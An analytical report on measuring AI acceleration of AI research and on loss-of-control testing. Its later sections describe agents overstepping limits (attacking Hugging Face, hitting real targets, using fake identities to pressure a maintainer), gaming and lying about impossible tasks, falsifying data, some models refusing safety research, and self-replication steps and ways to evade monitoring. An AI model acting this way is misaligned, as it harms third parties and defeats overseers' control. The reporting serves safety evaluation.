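Anthropic has a task on which scores can keep rising. The model being tested receives code that trains a small language model, and its score is how many times faster it can make that code run. The speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. This is striking progress on one kind of engineering, but the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Code that good engineers had already tuned would leave much less to gain. Making training 52 times faster also would not make research 52 times faster, since researchers still have to decide what to train and work out what the results mean.

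### The objection from judgement

All these scores come from problems that someone else chose and specified. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that much of AI research does not consist of such problems. Researchers have to pick hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and notice when an approach has failed and they need to start again, all without a scoring program to check their choices.

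Training methods make this more serious. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much in other areas. A benchmark made of checkable tasks therefore tests the kinds of work on which models are likely to have improved most.

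AI-written papers have passed peer review, but Kirgis and colleagues consider it too erratic to use as an alternative test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

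In what they call shadow evaluation, researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that humans had submitted to NeurIPS. They then asked people who had written the original papers to review the agents' work. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for spreadsheet-like tables is given data unlike the data it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credit for computing, and access to the web. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were not yet public.

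The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nearly all who answered the question had expected an endless loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' hypotheses.

But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on tiny or hand-picked sets of data, dropped them when the first results were disappointing, and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A separate AI reviewer repeatedly told them the drafts were not good enough, often for reasons the human reviewers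 later gave, and they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when run on one of the questions.

Models also showed weak judgement in METR's November tests. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

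### The case for taking the scores seriously

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this but argue that the papers were too poor for bias to explain the result.

METR's curve also predicts both rejections. Suppose each original paper took two working months, or 334 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4 would have about a 15 per cent chance of completing a task that long, so it would fail both about 73 per cent of the time. The rejections alone therefore do not show that open-ended research is harder for agents than other tasks of the same length. The stronger evidence for that is that the agents stopped early with money left and did not act on criticism they had already received.

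Kwa and colleagues tested whether the gap between models' performance on tidy and messy tasks was growing. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate. If this also holds for research judgement, messiness only delays progress. However, even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, so the analysis provides little evidence about work that can't be scored automatically.

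In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* used company records to estimate how often agents complete research tasks at the company on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

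The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Agents at OpenAI still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, though METR had credited Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours some months earlier. Naam also calculates that the length of tasks agents at OpenAI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

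However, part of the gap may come from whose hours are counted. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, three of their hours could equal 15 to 54 hours for the outside contractors METR uses as its baseline. That range comes from a few problems at METR, so it shows only that the two sets of figures might be compatible. OpenAI's numbers also show that the length of tasks agents can handle grew rapidly at lower success rates. Agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison and this one can both be right if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable.

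It is also unclear how much judgement AI research needs from the machine. People can choose the questions and leave the engineering to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for the effect of this inside a company instead of in test scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-defined metric. If it is mostly the latter, RE-Bench and its successors test the right skills, but if progress depends on a few good choices of direction, an agent could score perfectly on all of these tests and still need people to make those choices.

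Judgement may be improving as well. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But its staff found none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with the newer rating unless the bar is well below usefulness. Two verbal grades are also too few to show a trend. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

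If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could get models to do good research sooner by rewarding them for work the reviewers approve. The shadow evaluations don't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Finding out would require some agent-written papers that human experts accept. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

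## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

An agent could pass every task in METR's suite without speeding up its developer's research. The staff might lack the computing power to run the extra experiments, or checking the agent's work might take as much time as the agent saves. Evaluators therefore have to compare how fast the company's models are improving with how fast they would improve if nobody there used AI. No frontier company has stopped using AI to allow that comparison, so evaluators have to estimate the second rate, and every method of estimating it has its own bias.

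Speeding up one task also speeds up the company's research by a smaller factor. Suppose programming takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster. What used to take a week now takes 55 per cent of a week, so the researcher gets through 1.8 times as much. If the experiments then have to wait for chips, the company gains less than that.

### Trials with developers

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial in early 2025 for which METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting up the larger ones so that each would take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

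The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. This gap of about 40 percentage points is a good reason to be wary of self-reports of how much AI helps.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR no longer trusted the trial's design.

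Some developers had become unwilling to work without AI and refused to join the trial because they would have to do half their work by hand. METR had also made recruitment harder by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

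This can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI cuts three of them to two hours each and the other seven to nine hours each, it saves 31 of the 100 hours. But if the developer keeps the three best tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 per cent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. The recorded times were also unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

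METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but the keenest users of AI would be even less likely to sign up. Developers' reluctance to work without AI will grow as the tools improve. Even a perfect trial of open-source programming would miss much of what AI researchers do.

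### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and a company can run them on its own researchers. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It asked them separately how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work was to their team with AI (value).

The gains in speed and value from AI can differ widely because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week with AI. They spend 30 hours on core research that would have taken 45 hours by hand. They spend the other 10 on dashboards and extra charts that would have taken 75 hours by hand, but are worth only as much as 15 hours of core research done by hand. All the week's tasks would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the gain in speed is threefold. The gain in value is only 1.5-fold,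 because the work is worth 60 hours of core research done by hand.

The median respondent to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 3 times as fast and, depending on the wording of the question, 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see finished work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

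Anthropic has used such surveys in its safety assessments. According to METR, fewer than 20 people answered the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while 130 answered a Slack poll for Mythos. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and framing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

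According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

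### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of data is a thin basis for this, and a rise in the share of work Claude leads need not mean faster research. If Claude took over 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work and needed no supervision, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much. The true gain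 could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if much of what Claude leads is minor experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

The share of code that AI writes has the same weakness. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but some of that code may be longer than a person would have written or do things that hardly matter.

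Because every measure has gaps like these, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking many of them together. It calls for evidence about both the extent of automation and its consequences, such as whether it speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. The table lists some of the paper's less familiar proposals.

| Metric | What a change could indicate | Who could begin tracking it |
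|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Computing is replacing staff | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| Researcher headcount | The company needs fewer people for its research | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| Distribution of computing power | The company is putting more into some kinds of research than others | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
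| How researchers spend their time | People are moving from doing the work to checking it | Companies, with time-tracking software from third parties |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People are giving up control of important choices | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| AI subversion incidents | AI systems are working against the people overseeing them | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
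| Reviews of past oversight | Errors are getting past human reviewers | Companies, at considerable effort |

Several of these measures track what researchers call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The researchers would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work. An estimate of acceleration alone would miss this, because research can speed up whether oversight is good or bad.

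### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the speedup across a whole company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount, training efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and documents, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

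The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The pace of progress is the slope of these numbers over time. If a company's index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, its progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.9.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about two since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of about 1.7, and the estimate rose when METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

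The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have been catching up with rivals, although the estimate would also fall if Anthropic had really sped up more than its rivals.

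METR's overall judgement is based on all the evidence it saw, including what Anthropic removed. Most of the staff on the project came to think that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3, and team members continued to disagree with each other. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends on how fast computing power grows.

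### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in training compute. Growth at the existing rate would not explain it, because compute was already growing before October 2025 and the earlier slope includes that effect. METR had the company's figures for training compute in many areas, and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

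METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as it was before the acceleration, METR's estimate implies that these other causes add about 20 per cent to the old pace. If they supplied more than half of the acceleration in late 2025 and have not weakened since, progress at that time was less than about 1.4 times the old pace.

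A twofold acceleration looks small beside the twelvefold gain that staff reported. One way to relate them is to suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to the amount of effective research labour, L, raised to a power a. If L rises 12-fold and progress rises 1.9-fold, then:

12ᵃ = 1.9, so a = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.26

With this value, doubling the labour would raise the pace of progress by only about 20 per cent. But the calculation assumes that staff are right about their gains and that AI caused the whole acceleration. It also compares a gain reported in October with the average pace over the previous year, and staff had weaker models for most of that year. The sixfold gain that staff reported for Mythos 5 would give a value of about 0.36 for *a*.

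*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a is 0.55. On that assumption, a true 12-fold gain in labour would have made progress almost four times as fast, and a 1.9-fold acceleration would require a gain of only about 3.2-fold. METR's survey and the 2025 trial both suggest that people overestimate their gains, so the 3.2-fold figure is easier to believe than the 12-fold one.

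To double the pace again, a company would need 3.5 times as much effective labour if a is 0.55, but more than 14 times as much if a is 0.26. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and is not confident in this finding.

### Total acceleration and AI's contribution

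AI R&D acceleration compares the pace of progress with AI to what the pace would be without it at the same moment. The slope of the index is used to compare today's pace with an earlier one. One comparison can show more than a doubling while the other shows less, as in these two invented cases, where the earlier pace is 1.

| | Pace today without AI | Pace today with AI | Total acceleration | Acceleration from AI |
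|---|---|---|---|---|
| More staff and better methods also help | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| Research has become harder | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

METR's figures resemble the first case. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the earlier pace, and AI would be speeding up progress by about 1.6 times (1.9 ÷ 1.18). At the same share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its earlier pace for AI to double the pace there would be without it.

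Anthropic's threshold requires the overall pace of progress to double, with plausibly substantial help from automation, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Hyperdimensional quotes the company's name for the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", but a total speedup just above twofold could meet it even if AI alone had sped up research by well under a factor of two.

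### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Zinner and Beacon Bot compared versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering and found that the company's position changed over two weeks. In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred once, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

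Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic also removed from the prospectus a sentence stating that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

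Some people at METR thought the threshold might have been crossed earlier. Ajeya Cotra said after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this.

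A company has good reason to act on expectations, because a new model's benchmark score reflects research done months earlier. If the company waits for the index to confirm a doubling, it will put safeguards in place late. But outsiders have little to check, since Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its determination is a reason for precaution, but it is weak evidence that progress has already doubled.

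### The doubts and the replies

METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If so, a return to an ordinary pace would look like acceleration. Anthropic's threshold partly guards against this by using the company's fastest earlier pace as the baseline. METR's estimate lacks this safeguard, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which strengthens the concern.

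The benchmarks in the index also consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade, on which models have improved fastest, so the index could overstate the acceleration. METR notes that it could also understate the acceleration, since it has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects were growing. Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of what he calls weak recursion, but not of the strong kind. He suspects that the company's researchers and managers usually specify the "well-specified tasks", and METR's finding that AI mainly assists people supports him.

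Another objection is that increased spending on computing power could explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use computing power to run experiments and AI agents. Ball points out that every frontier company has greatly expanded the computing power it uses to run models. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

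In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that proportion to METR's 80 per cent would attribute about 44 per cent to AI's help.

This objection is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have bought less and progressed more slowly, so one could reasonably credit AI with both the extra compute and the faster progress. The distinction matters more for policy. If progress depends heavily on research compute, a government could slow it by limiting that compute, as Tadepalli suggests, without restricting how researchers use AI.

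The missing evidence makes all these disputes harder to resolve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold a training method, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold a total such as the growth of research compute. Publishing that total would help to test Tadepalli's argument and reveal little to rivals about how to train a better model.

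### What would settle the question

McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast AI is progressing inside Anthropic and where the company stands relative to its policy. If Anthropic includes the growth of its research compute before and after October 2025, outsiders can work out how much of the acceleration that growth could explain. OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents complete do not measure how fast its models are improving. A comparable estimate for OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones, would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic.

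Later data will also help show whether AI is driving the acceleration, provided that METR or Anthropic fixes the method of analysis in advance. If it is, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, unless something else holds it back. If Anthropic was mainly recovering from a slow period, the pace should level off. Anthropic could also give an outside evaluator its forecasts for future models now, for the evaluator to compare with the results later. That would test the expectations behind the November determination without revealing them to rivals early.

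A trial inside a company could separate AI's contribution from other causes of progress. Researchers may refuse to work without AI, but a company could give its newest model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Managers who did not know which teams had the new model could judge the value of each team's work. The trial would measure the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI. Teams also share code and results, which would make the comparison less accurate. Even so, the trial would provide a comparison group that METR's assessment lacked, made up of researchers working at the same company in the same month with less help from AI.

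## Testing for loss of control

Evaluators who test for loss of control need evidence about both a model's ability and its propensity.

Ability alone is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of a model, because the programming skill that lets an agent move files between servers would also let it copy a model's weights. A company that judged risk by ability alone would have to treat most of its products as dangerous. Good behaviour alone doesn't show that a model is safe either. A weak model may not try to escape because it never noticed a way out, in which case its good record is little evidence that a stronger successor would behave well. Behaviour also depends on the situation, and a model that obeys every rule on easy tasks may break several when its task is impossible.

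### Splitting self-replication into parts

Most ability tests have concerned self-replication, since a model running on machines its developer doesn't control would be hard to switch off. An early METR document, *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, defined the ability by its parts, including making money, buying computing power and installing the model on new systems. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, turns such a list into a benchmark. Its designers started from the outcome and worked backwards to what an agent would need, a method they adapted from the fault trees that engineers use to analyse accidents. They arrived at four abilities:

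- obtaining the model's weights
- getting a copy to run on new machines
- obtaining the money or computing power to keep copies running
- keeping access to those machines without coming back under human control

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, which agents attempt in a closed environment with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. In one, the agent must set up a copy of itself that can do the same. The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of independent attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. The models handled cloud providers' websites well but failed the simulated identity check completely, and struggled to set up copies that would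 keep running.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI stressed that these gains came in simplified settings, and still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously. Its RepliBench results date from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover any 2026 models.

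Multiplying the success rates for the parts gives the rate for the whole chain only if success at one part has no bearing on success at the next. If a model completes each of four parts 60 per cent of the time, the product is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. But the true rate could be as high as 60 per cent if the same attempts tend to succeed throughout, perhaps because security is weak everywhere, or as low as zero if the attempts that get through one part tend to fail at another.

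Allowing three independent tries at each part raises the chance of completing all four from 13 to 77 per cent. In a real network, though, the first failure might raise an alarm and end the attempt. A small early mistake can also ruin a later step, which a test that starts every part afresh will miss. An average can hide a part that the model cannot do at all. For example, a model that scores 100, 100, 40 and 0 per cent on the four parts averages 60 per cent but would never complete the chain.

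AISI therefore concludes only that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate by itself. A model that can do them all might still fail at the whole task. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), comes closer to testing the whole task. It requires a model to create a working copy of itself that persists in different computing environments, and grades models by level.

### Observing what a model tends to do

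The easiest way to study propensity is a scenario test, which puts the model in an invented situation with a tempting wrong option and counts how often the model takes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after an automatic safety check has refused the agent permission to act. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In a similar test with warnings and access restrictions, Sol looked for a way round them in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

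AISI uses scenario tests to see whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, although two of them, both from Anthropic, often refused to help with the research.

Evaluators can run a scenario test thousands of times, which helps them detect rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs would probably have shown no falsification by Astra. But a scenario test can detect only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way.

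Testers can also give an agent a long, difficult task with realistic tools and study everything it does. These runs can reveal behaviour that nobody planned to look for. Their results are harder to quantify, because each run takes longer and two agents rarely misbehave in quite the same way.

Reviewing real use avoids artificial settings, but developers see only what their monitors catch, and only once the model is in use. OpenAI tried to get some of this realism before releasing Astra by reusing 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra and Sol each redid the last turn of every task, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Automatic monitors flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

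However, the monitors judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Part of the drop may therefore be due to the monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The simulation also covers only one turn of each task, so it is a poor test of plans that develop over many turns.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

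METR drew on most of these kinds of evidence in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The researchers relied more on hard tasks, reported incidents and the incentives that training creates than on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, to which they gave little weight.

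80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains the assessment in terms of motive, means and opportunity. The evidence on motive came largely from cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. In another case, an agent was instructed to use a service that had run out of credit, so it found a free one online and used that. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

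As for means, agents could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for and hide this from casual oversight. They were much worse at strategy. METR's researcher inside Anthropic collected 32 strategies against the company's monitoring, half of which were effective, and Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling which ones worked.

Opportunity depends on the company's defences, so no test of the model alone can measure it. The researcher, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had been able to read his notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. He estimated a model that kept misbehaving would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

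METR judged it plausible that agents at these companies had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

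The agents mostly broke rules to finish a task or to appear to have finished it, so 80,000 Hours overstates the evidence about their motives when it describes the models as pursuing "their own independent goals". An agent that takes extra computing power for either purpose has less reason to keep it after the task than one that seeks power for its own sake.

The reassuring half of the conclusion may not last. It rests partly on METR's finding that the best models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, which let monitors read their reasoning. By September, OpenAI had reported that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

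### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation used difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking tasks. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* summarises METR's account as one of agents with an impossible task looking for a way out.

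Earlier tests had linked this kind of misbehaviour to pressure to complete difficult tasks. METR's May report found that agents routinely overstep limits when tasks are hard, and OpenAI's own tests showed a similar pattern. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for its predecessor.

The test results had not indicated that hundreds of agents might act together. METR had called the deployments it thought plausible "minimal", and its statement that agents could not hide a large one assumed that the company was actively looking for it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

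OpenAI has since begun to test how agents respond to one another. In one scenario, an agent with an ordinary browsing task finds a message board containing improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. Sol's result suggests that such a test could have given some warning in June if it had existed then.

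### AISI's 122 runs

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents in a British government test also began acting against real targets. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, and ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

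In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These percentages are unreliable estimates of propensity. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

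The setting was more realistic than a scenario test because it had real websites, real people and a hard task with many steps. It was less like a public product because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so this was not an escape. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.

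OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. But some agents broke the limits of the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. Open access allowed an agent to reach a stranger's software project, but it doesn't explain why the agent invented people to deceive the maintainer. AISI still doesn't know how far the agents believed the exercise was fictional, which makes it hard to infer what they would do elsewhere.

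### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation based on such incidents. The agent faces a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. It can carry out a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that others rely on. The agent cannot reach anything outside the test, and other AI models write all the responses it receives.

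The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, only 2 of 500 runs went out of bounds. This change to the instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30, so none of these figures should be read as Astra's general rate of misbehaviour.

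OpenAI's own test after the Hugging Face incident gave the opposite ranking. It used the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a honeypot beside the real target. The honeypot was a vulnerable service that offered a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was 55.4 per cent.

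| Test | Forbidden option | What was real | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July runs | Acting on the open internet | Websites and people | 1 of 35 runs | None reported |
| AISI's simulation | Attacking outside software | Nothing outside the test | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | Attacking a planted service | Working software in a test network | 48% | 0% |

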